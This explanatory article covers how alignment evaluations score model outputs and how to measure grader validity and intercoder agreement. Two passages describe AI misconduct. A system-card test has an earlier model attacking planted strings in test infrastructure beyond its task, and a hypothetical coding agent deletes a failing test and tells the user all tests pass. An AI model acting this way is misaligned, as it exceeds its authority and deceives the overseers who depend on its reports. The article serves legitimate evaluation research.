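# The validity of fixed-rule automatic scoring in alignment evaluations

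## How alignment evaluations are scored

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without causing harm. Alignment evaluations are tests of how well a system does this. Most now test large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text. These models answer questions, write code and, when a developer connects them to other software, take actions on a computer. A test may check whether a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, repeats a popular falsehood, mentions in its written reasoning the hint that led it to an answer, or deletes files that the user wanted to keep.

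Alignment evaluations score the text or actions a model produces. The scorer can be a person, a second language model, or a short program that applies a fixed rule, such as searching for the phrase "I cannot" or comparing the answer with a key. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same output the same score, but they can fail a good answer because of its wording and pass a bad one that happens to contain the right string. How often this happens depends on the property being tested, and can be measured only by comparing the rule's scores with a better judgement of the same outputs.

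### From prompt to claim

Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes an evaluation as an input given to an AI system and grading logic applied to its output. Published research adds two steps. After writing the prompts and labeling each of the model's outputs with a scoring rule, the researcher calculates a rate from the labels and bases a claim about the model on that rate.

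OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, contains an example in which the last step is the weak one. OpenAI took very hard computer-security exercises, in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, and planted a second string in the surrounding test infrastructure, where the model had no legitimate reason to look. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted location in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect limits on its authority elsewhere, since the test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

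The choice of scoring rule alone can greatly change the share of replies marked unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had 13 openly available models answer the prompts from five safety benchmarks (published sets of test prompts, each with its own scoring method) once, then ran all five scorers over the same replies. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97.4% of replies unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12%. The gap comes mainly from what each scorer counts as unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that looks like an answer, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful detail. Keyword lists don't explain the gap, since all five scorers use language models. OpenAI similarly cautions readers against directly comparing scores with those in its older system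 cards, because graders, policies and datasets have changed in between.

### Three kinds of grader

A fixed-rule scorer is a program that applies a stated rule, so the same output always gets the same score. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes several. One checks whether a target string appears anywhere in the output, which is called string matching. Another checks whether the string appears at a set position or makes up the whole output. A third extracts an answer with a regular expression (a formula for a pattern of characters) and compares it with the answer key. Comparing the whole answer with the key is called exact match. For code, the rule is usually a unit test, a small program that runs the model's code and checks the result.

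Evaluations of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also use state checks, which are scripts that inspect files, databases or logs after the run. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, and the state check looks for the reservation in the database rather than relying on the agent's statement. Fixed rules for agents may also examine which tools the agent called, in what order and with what parameters, as *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes.

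Human graders label outputs using a written guide. Their labels usually serve as the reference for judging other graders, though they sometimes disagree with each other. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three authors independently labelled 200 replies as refusals or not, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A model grader is a language model asked or trained to score another model's output. It can recognise a refusal whose wording nobody listed beforehand. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists the familiar biases of model graders: a preference for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and for the grader's own writing, and "criteria drift", a shift in the standard during an assessment.

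| Grader | Cost | Repeatability | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Close to nothing per output; some labour to write and maintain the rule | Complete, for the same output and the same version of the rule | Fails valid answers in unexpected wording; passes superficial matches |
| Person | High, and slow | Imperfect, within one person and between people | Fatigue, different readings of the guide, lack of expertise |
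| Model | Low per output, but more than a rule | Often imperfect; may change with the model version or the instructions | Favours length, position or style; misreads the criterion |

Cost is no longer a strong argument for using fixed rules to make simple judgements. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), 2,000 refusal judgements by a commercial OpenAI model cost $5.07, about a quarter of a cent each. A person who spent thirty seconds on each reply would need almost seventeen hours. Fixed rules still have the advantage that anyone can read them, rerun them years later and trace an odd verdict to the line that caused it. A small classifier with frozen weights can be as repeatable, but nobody can tell from its weights why it classified a reply as a refusal.

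### Two replies and a keyword list

Refusal is a good example of how a rule goes wrong, because so many studies have used lists of phrases to detect it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of models that turn down harmless requests, uses a typical list. Its program converts the reply to lower case, strips any spaces at the front, and counts the reply as a refusal if it begins with one of about twenty phrases, including "i'm sorry", "i cannot", "i'm not able" and "it is not ethical".

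Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model replies, "That isn't something I'll help with." This is clearly a refusal, but the program records compliance because "that isn't" is not on its list of refusal phrases. Suppose another user asks how to get into a house after losing the keys, and the reply begins, "I'm sorry you're dealing with this; here is how." The program records a refusal because "I'm sorry" is on the list, even though the model went on to help.

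The rules can be repaired, but each repair leaves some errors in place or introduces new ones. One of the patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* requires "I'm sorry, but I" followed by "can't", "cannot" or "won't", so it correctly ignores the sympathetic reply about the keys, but it would also miss the refusal "I'm sorry, this is where I stop." Adding "that isn't something i'll help with" to the list catches that wording but no other new one. Searching the whole reply instead of its opening finds refusals that come late, but may also match "I cannot stress enough how important ventilation is" in the middle of a set of instructions.

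The errors can also affect some models more than others. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), which uses a list of refusal phrases, acknowledges that its phrases suit English benchmarks and the models it tested, and that refusals open differently in other models and languages. If one developer trains a model to say "I can't help with that" and another trains a model to decline in varied, conversational language, the list will produce different refusal rates even if both models refuse equally often.

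### Counting a grader's errors

Researchers measure such errors by labeling a sample of outputs by hand and cross-tabulating these human reference labels with the automatic scores. The appendix of *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares hand labels with a phrase list's results for replies to 50 harmful instructions. The list correctly classified every compliant reply, about 36% of the refusals, and about 68% of the replies overall. These figures fit only a split of 25 refusals and 25 compliant replies, which gives the following counts with refusal as the measured property.

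| | Human label: refusal | Human label: compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list: refusal | 9 true positives | 0 false positives |
| Phrase list: compliance | 16 false negatives | 25 true negatives |

A false positive is a case where the grader reports the property and the reference says it is absent; a false negative is a case where the grader misses it. Three ratios summarise the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the grader labels correctly, here 9/25, or 36%.
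- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the grader labels correctly, here 25/25, or 100%.
- Precision is the share of the grader's positive labels that are correct, here 9/9, or 100%.

The sensitivity estimate is rough because it is based on only 25 refusals, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 55%. Even so, the headline refusal rate is much lower when responses are scored with the list (18%) than with the human labels (50%).

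An overall refusal rate can be accurate even when some of the individual labels are wrong. In the same appendix, Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, correctly labelled 84% of the refusals and 88% of the compliant replies, missing 4 refusals and wrongly flagging 3 compliant replies. These errors nearly cancel, so the resulting refusal rate is 48%, close to the true rate of 50%. If only 50 of 1,000 replies were refusals, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 42 of them and wrongly flag 114 compliant replies. Its precision would fall from 88% to 27%, and the reported refusal rate would be 15.6% instead of 5%. A grader's precision on one set of outputs therefore can't be assumed to hold on a set where the property is rarer.

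Whether an error is called a false positive or a false negative also depends on which property the evaluator reports. Studies of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse, often count every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Compliance is then the positive label, so the 16 missed refusals become false positives, and the attack success rate would be 82% by the phrase list, compared with 50% by the human labels.

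Researchers sometimes confuse these ratios in published figures. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) attributes a "31.2% false positive rate" to ToolEmu, a test in which a language model imitates the tools that an agent uses. The figure comes from a check of ToolEmu's precision, in which people confirmed 68.8% of the failures it had identified. It does not show how many harmless runs ToolEmu wrongly flags, which is needed to calculate specificity.

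### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that its users say it measures. The phrase list in the table above is reliable but has poor validity as a measure of refusal. It finds 9 refusals in those 50 replies every time it is run, 16 fewer than the true count. Repeatability is not evidence of validity, since a rule that labelled every reply with an even number of letters a refusal would be just as repeatable.

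Psychologists have a formula for how reliability limits validity. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, the correlation between a measure and the thing it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, for example, can reach a correlation of at most √0.40, or about 0.63. A fixed rule applied to fixed outputs has a reliability of 1, so its maximum correlation is 1, but its actual correlation may be lower. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise describes reliability as necessary but insufficient for validity.

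A fixed rule's perfect reliability applies only to the scoring step. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so running the same prompts again produces different replies and a somewhat different rate, whichever grader is used. Rewording the prompts can also change the rate.

A larger sample reduces random scoring errors but not systematic ones. If a model grader labels borderline replies inconsistently, part of that noise averages out over many prompts. A keyword list makes the same mistake on the same wording every time, so adding prompts only narrows the statistical uncertainty around a wrong number. Model graders also make systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too highly, so replacing the list with a model does not remove the problem.

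Evidence that a fixed rule is valid has to come from outside the rule. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to model graders and describes several kinds of such evidence, which also apply to a refusal list. Researchers can check whether the list covers the ways models refuse and whether its labels agree with those of careful human readers. They can also check whether the score responds to something else, such as how apologetic a model is, and whether the refusal rate predicts anything about harm once people use the model.

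Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of outputs with a yes-or-no property. They object to reading such proportions as probabilities of harm, because the proportions ignore how often people make each kind of request and how bad the result would be. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate. Multiplying the share of prompts not refused by the frequency of such requests in real chat logs gives roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. A flawless refusal detector would make the refusal rate correct, but inferring safety from that rate would still require an argument.

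### How common fixed rules are

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count, in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for language model benchmarks. They filtered the 2,189 matches with a language model and then by hand, which left 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded these using the same questionnaire.

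| Scoring method | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft matching (partial credit against a key) | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model grader | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because many benchmarks combine methods. Exact matching is clearly the most common method, but the figures cover benchmarks in general. Only 8.1% of the sample, about 36 benchmarks, concerned alignment, and Bean and colleagues do not report scoring methods separately for that group. The coding was also only moderately reliable. When second reviewers recoded 46 papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, though it was probably higher for whether a benchmark uses exact matching than for whether its central concept is contested. The review leaves out tests that companies release without submitting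 them to a conference, and it stops at 2024, before much of the move to agents and model graders.

Newer evidence suggests that the scoring method depends on the type of test. For free text, *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls model graders the default. The scoring table in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) supports this, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, grading all ten safety benchmarks and fixed rules scoring only five tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Multiple-choice questions are still scored by fixed rules because they are easy to score automatically, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen observe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. *Safety Under Scaffolding* scores three of its four safety measures against an answer key, partly to avoid the biases of model graders.

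Most safety benchmarks for agents are scored by fixed rules. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues catalogued up to March 2026, 28 use rules or state checks, 7 use a model grader, 4 combine the two and 1 uses human-written rubrics. Their text calls model grading "the dominant paradigm", but their own tally contradicts this. Phrase lists are also still in use. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses one to pick out training examples that open with a refusal. If the list misses a phrase, the error distorts the description of the data rather than a model's score.

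## Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers need to check human labels before using them to judge a keyword list. Content analysts have worked on that problem since at least the 1950s. They are social scientists who turn newspaper articles, speeches and other texts into data by having people, called coders, sort them into categories. Their methods for testing coders apply to model replies with little change.

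### Testing a coding scheme

Coding starts with a codebook, written instructions that define each category and explain how to handle mixed cases. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* describes the usual cycle. A second person codes the same texts, and the researcher calculates how often the two codings match, with and without a correction for chance. The researcher then reads the cases where they differ, revises the scheme and repeats the process until agreement is good enough.

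Revising the coding instructions can raise agreement a great deal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students each coded 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. One task was to decide whether a text discussed a foreign adversary's domestic politics, and their chance-corrected agreement on it was only about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement rose to 0.64. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the same three people recoded the same texts.

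A proper test needs fresh texts, and ideally fresh coders. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, requires coders to work without talking to each other, using only the same written instructions. They must also be ordinary enough that other people could replace them. Letting coders discuss hard cases or settle doubts by consensus raises agreement without making the scheme any easier for an outsider to apply. Choosing coders with a stake in the result has the same effect, and in many alignment papers the authors label the outputs themselves.

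*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audits a chatbot that helps people think about their careers. Two coders compared notes on 40 turns of conversation and revised the codebook, then independently coded 200 new turns to test their agreement.

Krippendorff distinguishes three properties that people often run together under the word "reliability":

- Stability means that a coder who codes the same texts again gives the same labels.
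- Reproducibility, or replicability, means that different coders working independently from the same instructions give the same labels.
- Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard.

Stability is the weakest evidence and accuracy the strongest. Trusted standards rarely exist, though, so Krippendorff recommends testing reproducibility.

A fixed-rule scorer is stable because it always gives the same response the same score. To test reproducibility, two programmers would each write a rule from the same written definition of refusal, without consulting each other, and then compare the results. Running one program on a second computer does not test this, because both runs apply the same programmer's reading of the definition. Comparing a rule with human labels tests accuracy if the labels can be trusted as the correct answers. Otherwise, it only measures agreement between two coders,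 the program and the human.

### Kappa and alpha

Two coders who label texts at random will still agree on some of them, and on most of them if both use one label nearly all the time. The usual coefficients therefore correct for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, gives the formula for Cohen's kappa as:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

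Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha works for any number of coders and tolerates missing labels. It can also handle ordered or numerical scales, on which a near miss counts for less than a wide one. For two coders, two labels and no gaps in the data, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces it to:

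α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of labels (two per item), n₀ and n₁ are the counts of each label, and d is the number of items on which the coders differ.

Suppose that a person and a keyword rule both label 100 replies as safe or unsafe, with these results:

| | Person: unsafe | Person: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rule: safe | 15 | 75 | 90 |
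| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The person and the rule agree on 80 of 100 replies, so raw agreement is 80%. The person labels 20% of replies unsafe and the rule labels 10% unsafe. By chance, both labels would be "unsafe" on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of replies and "safe" on 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, so Pₑ is 0.74. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. Of the 200 labels, 30 are "unsafe" and 170 are "safe", and the coders differ on 20 replies, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 20) / (170 × 30), or 0.22.

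The low coefficients are a much better guide to this rule than the 80% agreement. If the person is right, the rule finds only 5 of the 20 unsafe replies, half of its flags are wrong, and it gives an unsafe rate of 10% instead of 20%. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from about 0 to 0.46. James recommends always reporting such an interval.

For two coders with complete data, alpha and kappa are close but not equal, as the example shows, although James treats them as equivalent. The difference matters a little for keyword rules. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa uses each coder's own habits as the baseline, so systematic disagreement can raise it. Altering the example shows this effect. If the person and the rule each flag 10 replies that the other passes, kappa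 is 0.22. If all 20 disagreements are replies that only the person flags, kappa rises to 0.27, even though the rule now misses 20 of 25 unsafe replies and its reported rate is further off. Alpha is 0.22 in both cases.

Both coefficients treat the two coders as interchangeable, so neither separates missed cases from false alarms. When one coder is a human reference that the evaluator trusts, sensitivity and specificity measure these two errors separately and should be reported with the coefficient.

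### When the behaviour is rare

Many alignment evaluations look for something rare, and in such cases raw agreement can be high while chance-corrected coefficients are low. In four of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders agreed more than 85% of the time on each of these tasks, yet alpha was below 0.45. On texts about climate change as a security issue, they agreed 87% of the time and alpha was 0.43. On gun control, they agreed only 72% of the time, but alpha was almost the same at 0.41. With 100 texts and so few positives, changing a single label can change alpha substantially.

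Some researchers see these low values as a defect of the coefficient, since the coders do agree on nearly everything. They have a point, because kappa can fall even when the classifier stays the same. If half of all replies are refusals, Llama Guard, the classifier described earlier, agrees with the human labels 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If 5% are refusals, agreement rises to 88% while kappa falls to 0.36. But the classifier's precision also falls steeply, so anyone using it to find refusals has good reason to take the lower kappa seriously.

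A common response is to report a coefficient that is less sensitive to rare labels. One is prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which with two labels equals 2 × Pₒ − 1 and so only rescales raw agreement. Another is Gwet's AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement. James describes this estimate as more stable when the labels are unbalanced. The table below compares the keyword rule from the worked example with a useless rule that labels every reply safe.

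| Measure | Keyword rule | Rule that calls everything safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies found | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | −0.11 |

AC1 is higher for the useless rule. The adjusted measures are a reasonable way to describe how often two coders agree overall, but they are poor evidence that the coders can spot the rare behaviour.

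Nepal and colleagues had this problem with their code for "challenge", a turn in which the chatbot raises a doubt that the user had not. Kappa between the two human coders was 0.34, and the prevalence-adjusted version was 0.86, which corresponds to agreement on 93 of 100 turns. Given both figures, the coders must have agreed on only about two challenges per 100 turns, with seven more turns that one coder marked and the other did not. Most of their agreement was therefore on turns that neither marked, and they agreed rather badly on which turns were challenges.

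Sometimes the absence of a behaviour is rare. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism between people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or avoid contradicting them. A researcher and a model grader both coded 19 test transcripts. The researcher found sycophancy in 18 and the grader in 17, and they agreed on 94.7% of the transcripts, with a kappa of 0.64. They also agreed 94.7% of the time on whether GPT-4o praised the user's insight, but kappa was 0.

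One transcript accounts for the difference. The grader recognised the only conversation that the researcher had coded as free of sycophancy, but missed the only one coded as free of praise. A second human coder then found sycophancy in all 19 transcripts, and against those labels the same grader output has 89.5% agreement but a kappa of 0. One negative case is too few to show whether the grader recognises conversations without sycophancy, whichever coefficient is used. The study needed more such conversations in its test set. However, collecting them on purpose makes them more common in the test set than in the full data, so a kappa from one does not apply to the other.

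### How much agreement is enough

Researchers have no agreed minimum for intercoder agreement. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, list three common rules of thumb. Researchers in a lenient tradition dating from Landis and Koch (1977) accept values just above 0.4, Krippendorff asks for more than 0.8, and many researchers compromise on 0.67. Of the 14 tasks coded by Nakamura and colleagues, seven pass at 0.4, three at 0.67 and one at 0.8. Nepal and colleagues follow the lenient tradition in calling values from 0.65 upwards "substantial", while Krippendorff would reject data at that level for most purposes.

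Sampling error makes it uncertain whether agreement meets a cut-off. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value is below 0.70 is about 1%, but the probability that it is below 0.80 is about 95%. Hayes and Krippendorff also dismiss the common practice of testing whether agreement is significantly better than chance, because data can pass that test and still be far too unreliable to use.

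A sensible cut-off depends on what the labels are for. Baden and colleagues cite simulations by the communication researcher Stefan Geiss in which fairly weak reliability was sometimes good enough in large samples, while detecting subtle patterns in small samples required high agreement. These results support leniency in some cases, but they offer little support for it with keyword rules. Researchers can recover a signal from noisy labels when the errors are more or less unstructured, and Baden and colleagues point out that errors made by computer programs are always structured.

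### Reliability at the expense of validity

Krippendorff warns in his textbook *Content Analysis* that researchers who pursue high reliability tend to lose validity. The easiest way to make coders agree is to take away their judgement. Nakamura and colleagues use keyword counts as the extreme case, since anyone can replicate a count exactly but it usually measures the original concept badly. Telling coders to mark every unclear case as negative also raises agreement, but any errors on those cases will then be false negatives.

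High agreement between coders can make a bad scoring rule look good in an alignment evaluation. Suppose a codebook defines a refusal as any reply that contains "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Two coders would agree almost perfectly with each other and with a keyword list built from the same phrases, but all three would record "That isn't something I'll help with" as compliance. The high kappa would show only that the coders had followed the same rule as the program. Human labels are a useful check on a keyword list when the codebook defines refusal by what the reply does for the user, even though coders will then disagree more often.

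High agreement among independent coders shows that people other than the codebook's author can apply the definition, and that the labels don't depend much on who assigned them. It cannot show that the definition captures the property in the study's title. James makes the same point and notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Shared mistakes can also produce it, and model graders can agree with one another and all be wrong.

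Low agreement is harder to interpret. The instructions may be vague or the coders careless, and in either case better instructions or training should help. The text may also support more than one label.

### When careful people disagree

Krippendorff regards reliability as a precondition of validity, and most content analysts follow him. Baden and colleagues dispute the step from disagreement to error. They describe "valid disagreement", which arises from the text and which a new group of coders would reproduce. It can happen in three ways, each of which has an obvious counterpart in the scoring of model replies:

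- The text may give too little information. A model that answers a question about poisons with "It depends what you need it for" has neither refused nor complied.
- The text may carry several meanings at once. A short story about a bomb-maker can be both fiction and a partial set of instructions.
- The categories may overlap. A reply that declines to name a drug dose and gives the number of a helpline fits both "refusal" and "safe redirection".

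If disagreement comes from the texts, different kinds of coder should struggle with the same ones. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by setting aside each human coder in turn and checking whether the other two agreed. In the seven tasks with higher reliability, labels from 13 language models matched the third coder's label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they split. The models and 165 paid online workers also disagreed among themselves far more on the texts that divided the human coders. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in the texts or the codebook, but it does not show which. The jump from 0.27 to 0.64 after one codebook was rewritten suggests that vague instructions cause a good part of it.

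Researchers in language processing have reached similar conclusions. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that differences between human labels are often genuine and that datasets should preserve them. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how consistently each person would repeat a label, to separate settled opinions from slips. They then compared a classifier with each person's settled opinion instead of with the majority label. When the task was detecting toxic comments, the classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing, because it had learned the majority view well but a large minority of people held a different one.

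In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty of measuring agreement to the fact that raters usually have to choose one label. Two raters who each find both "safe" and "unsafe" defensible may choose different labels and appear to disagree, or choose the same label and appear certain. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable, and find that validating model graders against forced choices can lead researchers to pick a worse grader.

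A majority vote hides disagreement between coders. If three of five people call a reply unsafe, the reference label is "unsafe", and a rule that outputs "safe" is marked wrong even though two careful readers chose the same label. Dropping the disputed items avoids this unfairness but makes the test easier. Nepal and colleagues built their answer key from the items on which both coders agreed, which were 86% to 96% of the total, depending on the code. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, went further, using posts about academic research and keeping only those that three leading models had labelled unanimously. The best cheap models matched these labels 97% to 99% of the time. Haman acknowledges that this result applies to clear cases, and scores against any filtered key need the same qualification.

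Another option is to keep the disputed items and report a range. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting every ambiguous text as negative to get a lower bound and as positive to get an upper bound. Suppose that reviewers of the 100 replies in the worked example decide that 12 could reasonably go either way, and that 14 of the other 88 are clearly unsafe. The unsafe rate then lies between 14% and 26%, so the keyword rule's 10% is too low however the ambiguous replies are labeled. The method depends on reviewers correctly identifying the ambiguous replies, and it stops being useful when there are many. With 40 ambiguous replies, the bounds would be 40 percentage points apart, and the evaluator would do better to revise the codebook.

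## Agreement on where a passage begins and ends

In the examples so far, both coders had the same list of replies and only had to agree on a label for each one. Transcripts aren't already divided into passages to label. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model deceives its users needs coders to find the deceptive statements before they can count or classify them, and even careful coders may mark different words.

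Suppose a coding agent fails to fix a bug and deletes the test that exposed it. It then writes the user a 1,000-character reply that ends, "Done. I fixed the bug, and all of the tests are passing." Five coders look for the deceptive statement:

- Ana marks the sentence that begins "I fixed".
- Ben marks that sentence and "Done." as well, since the job isn't done.
- Chloe marks only "I fixed the bug", because the remaining tests do pass.
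- Dev marks "I fixed the bug" and "all of the tests are passing" as two separate statements, one false and one misleading.
- Eve marks nothing, because for her the deception lies in leaving out the deleted test.

All five think that the agent misled the user, but they would report one, two or no deceptive statements.

### Dividing, choosing and labelling

Content analysts call this unitizing. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, breaks it into three operations. Coders divide the text into segments, decide which segments are relevant to the research question, and give each relevant segment a category or value. He calls the relevant segments units and the text between them gaps. Ben and Ana disagree about where a unit begins. Chloe and Ana disagree about whether the claim about the tests is relevant. Two coders who both marked that claim could disagree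 about whether to call it false or misleading.

The choice of unit changes the result even when everyone agrees about the text. If 10 of 100 replies contain one deceptive sentence each, and every reply has 20 sentences, the deception rate is 10% by reply and 0.5% by sentence. A fixed-rule scorer has a unit even if its programmer never considered which one to use. String matching over a whole reply makes the reply the unit, so a long reply has more chances to match than a short one.

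Analysts can avoid arguments about boundaries by using a fixed rule to cut the text. Krippendorff's examples include book pages, 30-second stretches of conversation and the first 100 words of articles. Such units look objective because anyone can reproduce them, but he argues that they can produce meaningless data. Topics don't change at page breaks, and cutting a radio talk show every 30 seconds may separate a question from its answer. The analyst then can't know how much uncertainty the cuts have added.

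A program that cuts a model's reasoning every 200 characters might end one block with "I'll tell the user that everything passes" and start the next with "even though I deleted the failing test". Coders who see the blocks separately could agree that neither shows an intention to deceive.

Good agreement under fixed units therefore doesn't answer Krippendorff's objection. In *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion* (2022), raters scored the cohesion of groups using three lengths of fixed interval and two other ways of dividing the material. Their reliability was between 0.94 and 0.98 under every method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures are for the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable than any one rater's. They show that raters can score fixed intervals consistently, but not that a fixed interval is a sensible unit for judging cohesion.

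Krippendorff does not object to units that already exist and that everyone can recognise. In model transcripts, sentences, conversation turns and tool calls are often good candidates. Behaviours such as deception are harder to mark off, because they may take up half a sentence or run across several turns.

### Scores that are too strict or too lenient

When coders choose their own boundaries, the evaluator needs a rule for comparing the results. In the table, Ana's 50-character sentence is the reference for scoring the other coders and someone who marks the entire reply.

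| Marked text | Exact match | Contains the reference | Character F1 | Characters coded alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: the sentence and "Done." (56 characters) | 0 | Yes | 0.94 | 99.4% |
| Dev: two statements (15 and 28 characters) | 0 | No | 0.92 | 99.3% |
| Chloe: "I fixed the bug" (15 characters) | 0 | No | 0.46 | 96.5% |
| The whole reply (1,000 characters) | 0 | Yes | 0.10 | 5.0% |
| Eve: nothing | 0 | No | 0 | 95.0% |

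Exact match is far too strict here, because Ben gets the same score as Eve even though he differs from Ana by one short word. James notes that researchers who compare spans usually count only exact matches, so trivial differences can make their agreement figures look very low.

Character F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), counted in characters. With Ana's span as the reference, Ben's precision is 50/56, or 0.89, and his recall is 1. For a pair of spans, F1 equals twice the overlap divided by the sum of their lengths, so Ben's F1 is 100/106, or 0.94.

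A test that checks only whether the marked text contains the reference is too lenient. Anyone can pass it by marking the whole reply, even though the F1 is then only 100/1,050, or about 0.10. An automatic scorer that accepts the correct answer anywhere in a model's output is too lenient in the same way, because a reply that lists every possible answer will pass.

The last column overstates agreement when labels are rare. Eve marks nothing and still agrees with Ana on 95% of characters. F1 avoids this problem by ignoring text that neither coder marked, but it doesn't correct for chance. Dev's F1 is also nearly perfect, even though his coding has twice as many deceptive statements as Ana's.

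### From counting units to comparing them

Krippendorff traces the study of this problem to Guetzkow (1950), whose coefficient compared only the number of units that two coders found. If each coder marks 20 deceptive statements in a long transcript, they agree perfectly by this measure, even if none of the passages they marked overlap. Osgood (1959) and Holsti (1969) used a percentage index of whether coders chose the same kinds of predefined units, but it can't handle partial overlaps and doesn't correct for chance.

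Krippendorff published a chance-corrected coefficient in 1995. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (2004) extended the approach to passages that support more than one interpretation. The original coefficient was complicated enough to put people off, so he later offered a simpler version in his textbook. Stéphane Bouvry, Yann Mathet and Antoine Widlöcher tested the simpler version on artificial data and found it insensitive to some disagreements. Krippendorff withdrew it and published a replacement in 2014.

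The replacement has the same form as ordinary alpha, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. The new part is a function for the difference between a segment marked by one coder and a segment marked by another:

- For two overlapping units, take the total length they cover together and subtract the length of their overlap × (1 − d). Here d is the difference between their labels, which is 0 for identical categories and 1 for different ones.
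- For a unit that falls entirely within the other coder's gap, the difference is twice the unit's length.
- For two gaps, the difference is 0.

If Ana and Ben give their spans the same label, the difference is 56 − 50, or 6. If Ana labels hers "false" and Ben labels his "misleading", the overlap is not subtracted and the difference is 56. Dev's coding differs from Ana's by much more than his F1 of 0.92 suggests. With matching labels, his two statements differ from her sentence by 35 and 22, although he and Ana disagree about only seven characters. The function penalises him for splitting something that she treated as a whole.

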